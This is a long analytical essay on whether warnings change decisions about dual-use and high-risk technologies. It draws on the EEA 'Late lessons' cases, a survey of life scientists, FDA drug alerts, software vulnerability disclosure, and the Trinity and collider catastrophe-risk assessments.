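# Whether warnings about risk change research and deployment decisions in dual-use and high-risk technologies

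## What a warning has to do before it changes a decision

Dual-use research has a beneficial purpose, but its results could also be used to cause harm. The usual example is an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily, which may help people who design vaccines but may equally help someone who wants to start an epidemic. Gain-of-function research is biologists' term for work that gives an organism new or stronger abilities. High-risk technology is a broader term for machines, substances and software whose failure or misuse can seriously harm people who often had no say in their use. Examples include nuclear reactors, medicines, pesticides and the most capable AI models.

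People have always warned about high-risk technologies, and those in charge have responded in very different ways. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust injured the workers who breathed it and that its particles looked jagged, like glass, under a microscope. The British government decided to ban white asbestos a century later, in 1998. By then, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom, according to *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories that the European Environment Agency published in 2001.

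A warning is a statement, test result or incident that gives someone able to act reason to think that planned or current work may cause serious harm. Examples include a letter from an inspector, a batch of sick laboratory rats and a near miss on a runway. A warning can be a false alarm, meaning that the harm would not have occurred even without precautions. A changed decision is a stop, delay, redesign or restriction that would not have happened without the warning. A company that drops a product because it loses money, and then cites safety, has not changed its decision because of a warning.

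### Where a decision can change

Different people and organizations can stop or change a project at different stages. A funder can refuse to fund it. A laboratory can run a safer version of an experiment or decide not to run it at all. Researchers and journals can withhold a method from publication. A company can decide not to deploy a product, and whoever has deployed one can withdraw it.

As a technology develops, the evidence about its risks usually improves, but stopping it gets harder. At the funding stage, the critic often has an argument and no data, but a refusal only withholds a grant. By the time anyone considers withdrawal, the evidence may include harmed patients or dead fish, but factories, customers and habits may also depend on the technology. Publication differs from the other decisions because nobody can take back a published method.

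The drug DES, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, shows how slow withdrawal can be. Trial data from 1953 showed that it did not work for certain groups of mothers and did harm, but doctors reduced their use only gradually and marketing continued. Bans came 20 to 30 years later, after daughters of treated women developed a rare vaginal cancer. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the editors' synthesis of the cases in their 2001 collection, describes a more general problem, in which institutions and markets reinforce a technology once a society has committed itself to it, even against better alternatives.

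### Five conditions

People who warn often assume that developers will stop once someone tells them a method is unsafe. The assumption is not silly, since few developers want to hurt anyone. But it takes for granted that five conditions hold together:

1. The warning reaches someone with the authority to change the decision.
2. That person believes it.
3. The harm outweighs the gain, as that person counts them.
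4. Rivals do not remove the point of stopping.
5. The stop lasts until someone has dealt with the hazard.

A warning changes a decision only if all five conditions hold, so it can fail most of the time even when each condition is likely to hold. Suppose each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. The 80% figure is made up, and real values must vary a great deal from case to case.

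A hypothetical company sells a fungus spray against locusts. The regulator approved the spray because the fungus dies at human body temperature. A junior microbiologist finds that recent batches grow at 37°C and sends a report to the quality manager, who can reject a batch but cannot halt the product. He rejects two batches and files the report. The warning would go no further, but the microbiologist happens to mention it to the research director, who can halt the product. The director reasonably suspects a contaminated culture at first and orders a repeat. Six weeks later the result is the same, and the director believes it. She estimates a one in twenty chance that the spray will infect farm workers' lungs.

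But stopping would certainly lose the company a $40 million contract, whereas any workers who got sick would live in another country and fall ill after the director had left the job. Many directors would carry on. Suppose this one gives the workers' health full weight and decides to stop. The head of sales then tells her that two competitors use the same strain and that the ministry will buy from them, so the company will lose its contract and the workers will breathe the same spores. She persuades the competitors to hold off too. The following spring the locusts swarm, and her successor resumes selling the same fungus, now with a dust mask in every box.

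The microbiologist was right all along. Better laboratory work would have helped her only at the step where the director doubted the result.

### Where real warnings broke off

Most of these failures have counterparts in the agency's case histories. With MTBE, a petrol additive introduced to replace lead, the problem was who received the information. Regulators drew on people who knew about engines, combustion and air pollution, and essentially disregarded existing information about MTBE's persistence in water and the taste and smell it left there. *Twelve late lessons* uses the term "institutional ignorance" for cases where somebody in society has the relevant knowledge but the people who decide do not, and it reports this problem in most of its case studies.

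Disbelief is harder to identify, because it can look like caution. In 1974 the journal *Nature* published the chemical mechanism by which CFCs, then common in spray cans, could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. A satellite programme later recorded heavy ozone losses, but its analysts set the readings aside as suspect. An experiment designed for another purpose confirmed the hole over Antarctica in 1985. British officials did worse with BSE, or mad cow disease, repeatedly citing a lack of evidence of danger when nobody had looked for any. Vets identified the disease in 1986, but research on whether cows passed it to their calves began only in 1989. It eventually showed that they did. A warning can also reach the right people in time and still fail to convince them, as happened the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986.

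The preface to the 2001 collection describes a difficulty in weighing harm against gain that applies well beyond chemicals. The costs of prevention are tangible and come soon, and it is clear who will pay them, while the costs of doing nothing come later and fall on people whom nobody can yet name. Who suffers matters as much as how many people suffer. Britain and Sweden saw the costs and benefits very differently while British sulphur emissions seemed to damage mainly Scandinavian nature. Both countries realised that they were suffering only when major damage to British buildings came to light.

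The cases offer the least evidence about the effect of rivals. The closest they come is the observation that asbestos, PCBs (industrial chemicals once common in electrical equipment) and CFCs sold at prices that left out the damage they did, which kept better substitutes off the market. A manufacturer that gave up asbestos while others kept using it would presumably have had to compete with cheap asbestos. Competing on price is different from racing to be first, so evidence on races has to come from other technologies.

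Some responses to warnings did not last. In the late 1960s the Swann Committee, a British expert group, foresaw many of the problems that antibiotics in livestock farming would cause. Its recommendations were influential at first but became less so over the following decades, and nobody followed up its concerns about resistance until the 1990s. From 1906 onwards, people claimed that improved working conditions had made asbestos-related disease less likely, and they repeated the claim after each small improvement. The remaining danger took decades to show.

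### Why history is a poor guide

All this shows that warnings can fail at any link, but for two reasons it is hard to estimate from the historical record how often they do.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a warning. John Snow's advice on cholera is one of the clearest historical cases of a warning that worked. In ten days in 1854, about 500 people died in one London parish. Snow, a physician, traced the deaths to the Broad Street water pump and on 7 September recommended disabling it. The authorities removed the handle the next day, although the Royal College of Physicians had dismissed his theory as "untenable". They probably acted in part because a mistake would have meant only some annoyed residents and a longer walk for water. Snow very likely changed the decision, but it is unclear how many lives he saved, because the outbreak was already in decline when the handle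 came off.

Most successes are less clear. In the early 1970s the United States banned meat from sheep and goats with scrapie, a brain disease related to BSE, from human food and animal feed. The European Environment Agency says the ban "may have helped" the country avoid BSE. A stronger claim would be hard to support, because a disaster that did not happen leaves no victims and historians seldom write about it.

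Comparing places that received the same warning helps a little. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1977, three years after the *Nature* paper and several years before most of Europe did anything similar. Since both had received the warning, it cannot explain the difference. For the same reason, the comparison does not show what the United States would have done without the warning.

The other difficulty is that famous cases mostly ended badly. The agency's two collections show how this selection happens even when the editors are aware of it.

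For its 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency asked specialists to write up 14 cases, from collapsing fish stocks to mad cow disease. Each author had to say when the first credible scientific warning appeared, what regulators and others did or failed to do about it, what costs and benefits followed, and what future decision-makers could learn. The agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added 20 cases and asked seven questions instead of four. CHE's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), a set of slides on both volumes, lists some of the questions, including where the early knowledge came from and what arguments people used. An advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an international academy for occupational and environmental health, helped choose the topics.

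The editors picked the 2001 cases from well-known hazards whose effects science already understood. Every one was a "false negative", meaning something that governments treated as harmless until evidence of harm emerged. Because cases were chosen this way, the warning was right and the response was late in all of them, so they can't be used to estimate how often people heed warnings. The editors also looked for cases in which precaution proved unnecessary, and invited industry representatives to submit some. They found none they considered suitable, though people suggested the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived. A chapter in the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, was meant to fill this gap and covers 88 alleged false alarms.

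The later volume is also more mixed in other ways. According to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*, which carries the agency's announcement, five of its stories illustrate the benefits of a quick response. The editors chose the stories, so five out of 20 is not a response rate. Some of the other stories, such as those on mobile phones and nanotechnology, concerned dangers that scientists still disputed.

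Most of the authors had also taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, had discovered the ozone hole, and Peter Infante, who wrote on benzene, had carried out the first study to follow a group of exposed workers. The agency says this openly, and it had the advantage that the authors knew the material. But people who spent years trying to get others to listen may well remember the early evidence as clearer than it looked to those who had to act on it. This matters because the length of a delay depends on which early report the author counts as the first credible one.

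The collections are better at showing how responses failed than how often, and even their explanations of the failures need careful reading. Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001), the editors of the first *Late lessons from early warnings*, are sometimes credited with the view that a lack of political will mattered more than a lack of trusted information. The remark comes from the preface, signed by Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, the European Environment Agency's executive director. He wrote that the absence of political will "seems to be" the more important factor, and largely left the question to the reader. Grandjean repeated the remark in a footnote to *Science for precautionary decision-making*, a chapter of the 2013 volume.

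If Jiménez Beltrán is right, warnings failed more often because the people who received them had reasons to carry on than because the warnings did not arrive or convince. But nobody counted how often each happened. The same preface says that misplaced certainty about the absence of harm played a key role in most of the cases, which is a failure of belief, and the editors describe many of their twelve lessons as concerning information and its use. They do report that decision-makers ignored even late and loud warnings about asbestos, PCBs, the Great Lakes and sulphur dioxide for short-term economic and political reasons. Those four cases support his claim. It is less clear whether the other ten do, and the authors found questions about costs and benefits the hardest to answer, so the collection contains little of the cost-benefit analysis that would settle this.

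A better sample would start from warnings and follow each one forward, whatever the outcome. Allan Mazur did something close to this with 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects from fluoridation to birth control pills, some of which proved true and some false. But he studied how to recognize the true warnings early, not whether warnings led anyone to stop. His sample also consists of public alarms, so it would miss an engineer who quietly redesigns a part after reading a colleague's memo.

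## How often warned people change what they do

No study seems to have tracked warnings about hazardous technology and counted how many led people to stop. The closest measurement is a 2007 survey in which the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science asked American life scientists whether fear of misuse had changed their research. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2009) reports that 15% of those who answered said it had. These answers were self-reported. Researchers have observed behaviour more directly in medicine and software, where prescriptions and patches leave records.

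### What the life scientists reported

In a 2007 AAAS survey of its life-science members, 260 of the 1,744 who answered the question reported changing how they conducted or managed research because of concerns that someone might deliberately misuse it for bioterrorism. Each had ticked at least one of nine possible changes. AAAS e-mailed 10,000 members and reminded them six times; 1,570 completed the questionnaire and 384 filled in part of it.

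| Reported change | Respondents | Share of 1,744 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited conversations about the research | 156 | 9% |
| Decided against collaborating with particular people | 72 | 4% |
| Decided against a specific project or experiment | 69 | 4% |
| Decided against seeking funding for a project | 58 | 3% |
| Left a research area altogether | 49 | 3% |
| Modified a conference presentation | 40 | 2% |
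| Modified a manuscript | 38 | 2% |
| Decided against presenting at a conference | 31 | 2% |
| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 24 | 1% |

Limiting conversations was by far the most common change and probably the least disruptive, since a biologist who stops talking about an experiment can still run it. Dropping a project, not seeking money for one and leaving an area are more serious, because they mean that some research did not go ahead. The answers overlap, but the committee's published correlations between them imply that roughly 100 to 125 people ticked at least one of these three. That is 6 or 7% of respondents, which is a better estimate than 15% of how many gave up work.

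Scientists who thought their own work could be misused were more likely to report changes. Of the 213 who said their current research had dual-use potential, 38% had changed something, compared with 11% of the 1,153 who said theirs had none. The second group still included more people who had made changes, about 127 compared with 81. One possible reason is that the survey asked about current research but about changes made at any time. Someone who had abandoned a risky project might truthfully say that their current work was not dual-use, and the real gap would then be wider than 38% to 11%. But people who have already altered a project over fears of misuse are also more likely to call it dual-use, which would exaggerate the gap.

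The survey did not ask respondents whether anyone had warned them, so neither percentage measures how often scientists heed warnings. A colleague or funder may have warned some respondents, while others may have become worried on their own after reading about the anthrax letters of 2001. Most of the 85% who changed nothing were presumably not doing dangerous work.

### How far the survey can be trusted

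Four in five of the people invited did not answer. If none of them had changed anything, the share of all 10,000 who had would be 2.6%. How close that is to the true share is unknown, because AAAS cut the link between names and answers to protect anonymity, and the committee had no way to compare those who replied with those who did not. AAAS had also drawn the sample only from the 24,194 of its nearly 65,000 life-science members whose e-mail addresses it held. The National Academies therefore present the survey as a source of hypotheses, not conclusions.

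One sign that the replies were skewed is that a quarter of respondents said they had worked with select agents, which are microbes and toxins that the US government lists as dangerous and regulates. The committee estimated that fewer than 10% of American life scientists could legally have been working with them at the time. Some of the excess has other explanations, such as work done before registration became compulsory in 2002. Even if the true share were 10%, reweighting the answers would lower the headline figure only from 15% to about 12%. The skew could be much larger if worried people were generally more likely to answer surveys about bioterrorism.

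The answers were also self-reported, and nobody checked them. A scientist who dropped a project for several reasons may remember security as the main one, and respondents had to judge for themselves what they would have done without the concern. The select agent rules also bar foreign nationals from certain countries from access to listed agents, so a few of the 72 who decided against a collaboration may have been legally required to do so.

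The survey found more change than people who knew the field expected. In March 2008, 59 people at a biosecurity forum in Budapest, most of them life scientists, guessed by a show of hands how many American life scientists had acted to protect dual-use research of concern. Forty-three of them (73%) said fewer than ten, and only one said more than 250. The survey's low response rate doesn't make the majority's guess more plausible, because scientists who didn't reply could only add to the number who had acted. The guess could be right only if nearly all of the 260 scientists who reported changes were mistaken or untruthful, or had changed work too harmless to count as research "of concern".

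The specialists probably guessed low because the common changes, such as not having a conversation or not writing a grant application, leave no record. They could see changes to publication, but those were rare. By 2008, a few years before two papers on H5N1 bird flu made this kind of review widely known, the 11 journals of the American Society for Microbiology had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts. Only six, or about one in 2,700, were affected. Authors modified four, and the other two went unpublished because their authors would not supply full methods.

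The journals' record and the survey can both be right, because editors see only what scientists submit, and by then the cautious ones may have dropped the experiment or trimmed the paper. The two unpublished manuscripts are particularly hard to interpret. The researchers wanted to hold back details, but the journals would not accept the papers without full methods, because the society considers it bad science to publish work that nobody can repeat.

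Another small survey found far more change. In 2006, Fischer asked scientists how they had responded to the select agent rules, in a study for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. All 28 who replied had dropped at least one project involving a listed agent, and all had ended or altered an international collaboration. In the AAAS survey, only 24% of those who had worked with select agents reported any change. But Fischer's respondents were reacting to a regulation, which burdens scientists whether or not they believe in the danger. A laboratory might well give up a harmless project because registration was too much trouble and keep a riskier one because it had a large grant.

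Investigators reportedly withdrew one grant proposal and never pursued the project after reviewers at the National Institutes of Health raised dual-use concerns about it. This is the clearest case in this material of a warning changing a decision.

### What doctors did after drug warnings

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learns of a new danger in a medicine already on sale, it warns doctors and patients. Researchers can then use insurance and pharmacy records to see what doctors prescribed, rather than rely on doctors' memories. *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011) presents a systematic review that Dusetzina and her colleagues published the following year. They searched the literature from 1990 to 2010, screened 1,432 articles and found 49 studies of 16 drugs or drug classes. They excluded cases in which a drug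 came off the market, so the review mostly covers the effect of information.

The response depended heavily on the kind of advice given. Advice to monitor patients more closely had no large or lasting effect, and repeating it helped little. Advice against prescribing two drugs together worked, but usually only after more than a year or several warnings. When the FDA advised against a drug for one group of patients, doctors prescribed it less to both that group and other patients. *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a summary of the review, gives the example of antipsychotics for elderly people with dementia and describes the drop in prescribing to other patients as modest.

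Dusetzina also found that doctors cut their use of a drug faster when an alternative existed, and that prescribing was more likely to change for new users than for patients already taking the drug. A developer who has not yet started may similarly be easier to stop than one with a working product, though drug studies cannot establish that.

Later research suggests that the size of these effects is uncertain. In Canada, pharmacies were already dispensing much less rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, before the official warning of November 2007. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* (2013) could not determine whether the warning reduced dispensing further. Many of the older studies may have the same problem. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* (2018), which examined a warning about the bladder drug mirabegron, notes that simple before-and-after comparisons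 ignore existing trends and so may overestimate the effect. Studies that account for trends tend to find smaller or mixed effects, as the mirabegron study did.

A Scottish comparison is more encouraging because it covers two warnings about roughly the same drugs and danger. Regulators warned about antipsychotics for people with dementia in 2004 and 2009. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (2013) found much stronger evidence that the first warning reduced prescribing than that the second did. The warnings differed greatly in design and in how regulators distributed them, and the study links its results to earlier evidence that warnings work better when they tell prescribers clearly what to do. Because the comparison involves only two warnings, issued five years apart, other explanations remain possible.

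Randomised trials would show whether warnings cause people to change what they do, but the available ones concern a related subject. *Cardiovascular disease risk communication and prevention* (2024) pooled seven trials of whether communicating patients' risk of heart disease led clinicians to prescribe more preventive medicine. The odds of a prescription were 1.16 times those in the control groups, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.80 to 1.69, so the trials are consistent with anything from a modest fall to a substantial rise.

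People can also respond too much to a warning. Varenicline is a prescription drug that helps smokers quit. After the FDA's early communications about its safety, its use fell by 38.0% in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Drug Safety Communications* (2019) also found a decline among patients of the Veterans Health Administration, and warned that the drop in use may have harmed public health. Presumably some smokers who would have quit with the drug went on smoking. The study could not separate the effect of the FDA's warnings from that of the Veterans Health Administration's own safety measures.

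Even if doctors respond slowly and unevenly to FDA warnings, developers may not do worse when they are warned. An FDA warning has to reach a whole profession, and Dusetzina found that doctors and patients were largely unaware of the specific recommendations. Many doctors never took in the advice, so they had no chance to reject it. A warning given to the head of a laboratory does not have that problem, although developers have more reason to resist one. A developer who stops may lose years of work, while doctors can usually switch to another drug with little loss to themselves.

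### How fast software companies fixed known flaws

Software vendors resemble developers of hazardous technology more closely, because they made the product and must pay to repair it, while much of the damage from a flaw falls on their customers. A researcher who tells a vendor about a security flaw is giving it a warning, and the patch's release date shows when the vendor acted.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated that publicly disclosing a flaw made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is informative because vendors can know about a flaw before the public does. For those vendors, disclosure adds little information about the danger, but it exposes them to angry customers and their customers to attack.

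However, the estimate depends on a difficult adjustment. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted the same team's data, from 2001 to 2003, and found that publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched longer than privately disclosed ones. The blog's explanation is that people tend to report the worst flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After a rough adjustment for severity and other factors, the blog concluded that private disclosure made patches take 35% longer, and a revised model put the figure at 63%.

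That conclusion looks doubtful. In the kind of model the blog used, a positive coefficient normally means that a patch comes sooner, but the blog reads its positive result for private disclosure as a longer wait. If the variable is defined as the post says, the first model agrees with the raw data and contradicts Arora and colleagues. The post, which describes its own averaging as "hand waving", does not overturn a refereed paper. Still, the paper's support for the claim that publicity works depends heavily on the adjustment for severity.

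Newer evidence concerns the threat of publication. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. On a page first published in July 2019 and later updated with newer figures, Google Project Zero (2019) counted 1,629 flaws fixed within 90 days, 238 fixed in a 14-day grace period and 60 published without a patch. Counting the grace period, vendors met the deadline 96.9% of the time. According to Schoen (2022), vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws that the team reported from 2019 to 2021 and declined to fix 14. Willis (2020) recalls that when Project Zero started in 2014, some flaws took more than six months to fix.

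These are very high rates, but they come from Google's assessment of its own policy, with no comparison group. Nearly two thirds of the 376 flaws were in products from Microsoft, Apple and Google itself, companies that can afford plenty of engineers. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites worse results from a study of 1,396 vulnerability reports on packages for the programming language Python, in which 40.86% of the flaws were fixed only after public disclosure, with a median delay of two months. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports an analysis of 473 exploited flaws by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, which found that releasing working attack code before a patch did not make companies treat the problem as urgent.

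Even the good results are better evidence that warnings lead to repairs than that they lead people to stop. A bug report, such as one Project Zero sends Microsoft about Windows, identifies a specific fault that the vendor can reproduce, and the vendor keeps selling the product while it works on the patch. When a virology experiment is dangerous because it succeeds, there may be no comparable fault to fix.

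The threat of publication is also hard to use in other fields. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that disclosing a software flaw increases attacks in the short run, as does releasing the patch. Security researchers accept this increase because customers can install the patch. Someone who threatened to publish the recipe for a more contagious virus unless the laboratory stopped making it would be threatening to cause the harm they feared.

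Threatening to reveal only that a warning exists would avoid this. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor received the report, which product has the flaw and when the 90 days end (Willis, 2025). The details of the flaw stay private until later. The announcements should also help researchers. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that vendors and the organizations that coordinate disclosure seldom publish such dates. Without these dates, outsiders can see when a patch came out but not how long the vendor had known about the flaw.

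## When a warning should change a decision

Judging whether people heed warnings too rarely or too often requires a standard for when a warning should change a decision. A biologist who drops a project after a warning may be overreacting, and a doctor who keeps prescribing a drug despite a warning may have judged the danger correctly.

Carrying on has an expected loss of p × L, where p is the probability of harm given the warning and L is the loss if the harm occurs. Stopping gives up a benefit, B. Stopping is therefore better when p × L exceeds B, which is when p exceeds the stopping threshold, B/L.

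Suppose a laboratory project is worth $10 million but would cause $200 million of damage if it turned out to be dangerous. The threshold for acting on a warning is then a 10/200, or 5%, probability of danger. If the possible damage were $2 billion, the threshold would be 0.5%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes its title from this principle that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it has to be to justify acting.

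To work out p, the laboratory's director starts from how likely danger seemed before anyone warned her. If one in a hundred projects of this kind is dangerous, the odds are 1 to 99. She then multiplies by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a warning is if the danger is real than if it is not:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If reviewers warn about 80% of dangerous projects and 20% of safe ones, the likelihood ratio is 4. One warning raises the odds of danger to 4 to 99, a probability of 3.9%, and the director should continue. A second, independent warning raises the odds to 16 to 99, a probability of 13.9%, and she should stop.

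| Independent warnings | Probability of danger | If the director bears the whole loss (threshold 5%) | If she bears a tenth of it (threshold 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Continue | Continue |
| 1 | 3.9% | Continue | Continue |
| 2 | 13.9% | Stop | Continue |
| 3 | 39% | Stop | Continue |
| 4 | 72% | Stop | Stop |

The last column shows the case where nine tenths of the damage would fall on other people and the director ignores that share. She then weighs a loss of $20 million against the same $10 million benefit, so it takes four warnings instead of two before she stops. If she continues after the third, she may fully believe it and have calculated correctly. More evidence would eventually stop her, but so would making her pay for more of the damage, which is one purpose of legal liability.

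The director can respond to one warning by asking a second reviewer before deciding whether to stop. At a 3.9% risk, continuing without a second opinion has an expected cost of about $7.8 million. If she stops only when the second reviewer also warns her, the expected cost falls to about $3.8 million. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $4 million for the second opinion, or two fifths of what the whole project is worth.

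B also depends on what she would do instead. In the late 1970s, American officials worried that nitrites in cured meat formed carcinogens, but a ban could have increased botulism, which nitrites prevent. Hansen and Tickner report that in 1978 the US Department of Agriculture required less nitrite, combined with additives that block the reaction that forms the carcinogens. Within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of detectable carcinogens of this kind. A redesign that gives up so little is worth making at a much lower probability of harm than would justify a ban.

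In response to the objection that nobody has these numbers, *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that risk managers commonly have to estimate probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, and that they can't avoid this when doing nothing is one of the options. Rough numbers are often enough. A director who puts p between 10% and 40% doesn't need a better estimate if her threshold is 5%.

Institutions seldom say what threshold a warning must meet to change a decision. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) examined 15 European Union laws and judicial decisions that involved acting before the science was certain. It found that the levels of uncertainty and severity needed to justify such action were poorly defined.

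### Ten people with one argument

The second warning in the table counts as much as the first only because the reviewers formed their views separately. Suppose instead that one virologist finds that a strain spreads between ferrets, and nine colleagues who have read her results sign a letter repeating her conclusion. If her samples were contaminated, all ten are wrong. The nine saw only her results and would have signed whether or not the samples were contaminated, so their signatures have a likelihood ratio of 1 and don't change the odds. A director who mistook the letter for ten independent warnings would multiply the odds by about a million and feel certain of the danger, although its probability was still 3.9%.

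Colleagues add evidence when they repeat the virologist's experiment with fresh samples. They also add some, though less, when they check her arithmetic, because that rules out one way she could be wrong.

A reviewer's silence can also be evidence, if the reviewer has examined the project. In the example, silence has a likelihood ratio of 20/80, or one quarter, which exactly cancels one warning. Before acting on warnings from two reviewers, the director should find out how many others examined the project and raised no concern.

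### The bomb test and the colliders

Physicists have twice examined whether their own work might destroy the world, and both times they went ahead.

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, and the heat of a bomb might start a reaction that spread through all of it. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who was also at Berkeley with the group, calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reproduces in full a 1991 interview in which Bethe told the story. Emil Konopinski later did more thorough work at Los Alamos. A 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concluded that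 the heated air would always lose more energy as radiation than the reactions supplied.

So the warning reached the people in charge, they took it seriously, and the answer brought p close to zero. Their threshold for proceeding is less clear. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton decided the project should proceed only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million. That figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. Horgan gives it as one in three million.

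Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that the physicists' analysis contained no probability from which anyone could have derived Compton's figure of three in a million. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made it up, and that it was "far, far too large". Kent thinks Compton did say it, because Compton never corrected Buck. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that chance amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. A wartime official might well have accepted that for a decisive weapon, but the calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

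By the time of the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, a delay would have had serious drawbacks. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes the pressure to have a result before President Truman began negotiating with Stalin at Potsdam. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would destroy the world, though he did not believe in the danger. This initially displeased General Groves, who had ordered the test for that day.

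The second scare concerned particle colliders. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed a fear that the machine might make black holes, but added that it might produce strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of matter that could, in the worst case, convert everything they touched into more of themselves. He called such a disaster "not plausible", but the press reported it, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a review.

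Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that a catastrophe would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small pieces of it to last long enough, the collider to be able to make them, and the pieces to carry a negative charge. They thought each condition unlikely. They also pointed to the Moon, which cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. They saw no reason to delay, but declined to say what probability of disaster would be acceptable or to weigh the probability against the severity.

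A separate group of physicists had calculated that the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year life was below two in 100 million. Kent multiplied that limit by the world's six billion people to get up to 120 expected deaths, and argued that nobody would have authorised a machine that was certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rújula, a leading member of the group, called the multiplication "absurd".

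It is easy to misread, though not absurd. Two in 100 million was an upper limit on the risk, and Kent stressed that the true figure might be zero. He objected that physicists had presented such limits as reassuring by themselves. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the reviewers withdrew the phrase and relied more on their theoretical arguments. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation, and in 2003 its website still directed readers to the original version. Press commentaries calling the risk negligible had also relied heavily on that version, so they were not independent of it, just as the nine signatures were not independent of the virologist.

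In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, would make a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) responded in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that theory predicts such a black hole would evaporate at once. They added that if the theory were wrong, cosmic rays would already have made black holes here, since their collisions with the Earth have equalled about 100,000 LHC programmes.

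The comparison has a weak point, because particles from cosmic-ray collisions move fast and might fly straight through the planet, whereas those from a collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues replied that electrically charged black holes would have stopped inside the Earth anyway, and that even neutral ones would have stopped inside very dense stars, which still exist. They found "no basis for any conceivable threat". Four of the five authors worked at CERN, so the people judging the risk had an interest in the machine, though that doesn't make their physics wrong.

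### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A probability that small is hard to use because the chance of a mistake in deriving it is much larger.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this thought into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

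P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument holds. Suppose that estimate is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that total comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so refining the report's estimate to one in a trillion would hardly change it.

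The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One of the RHIC calculations had around 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give it about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error.

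Physicists have also made such mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, because the designers at Los Alamos had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. Nine years earlier, the same laboratory had concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. That analysis used pessimistic values for uncertain quantities, but this method cannot account for a reaction that nobody has thought to include.

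RHIC's safety case had a gap too. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe the alternative. Their corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not concealed a large danger. For the same reason, the two colliders' record since then of running without disaster is also weaker evidence than it seems.

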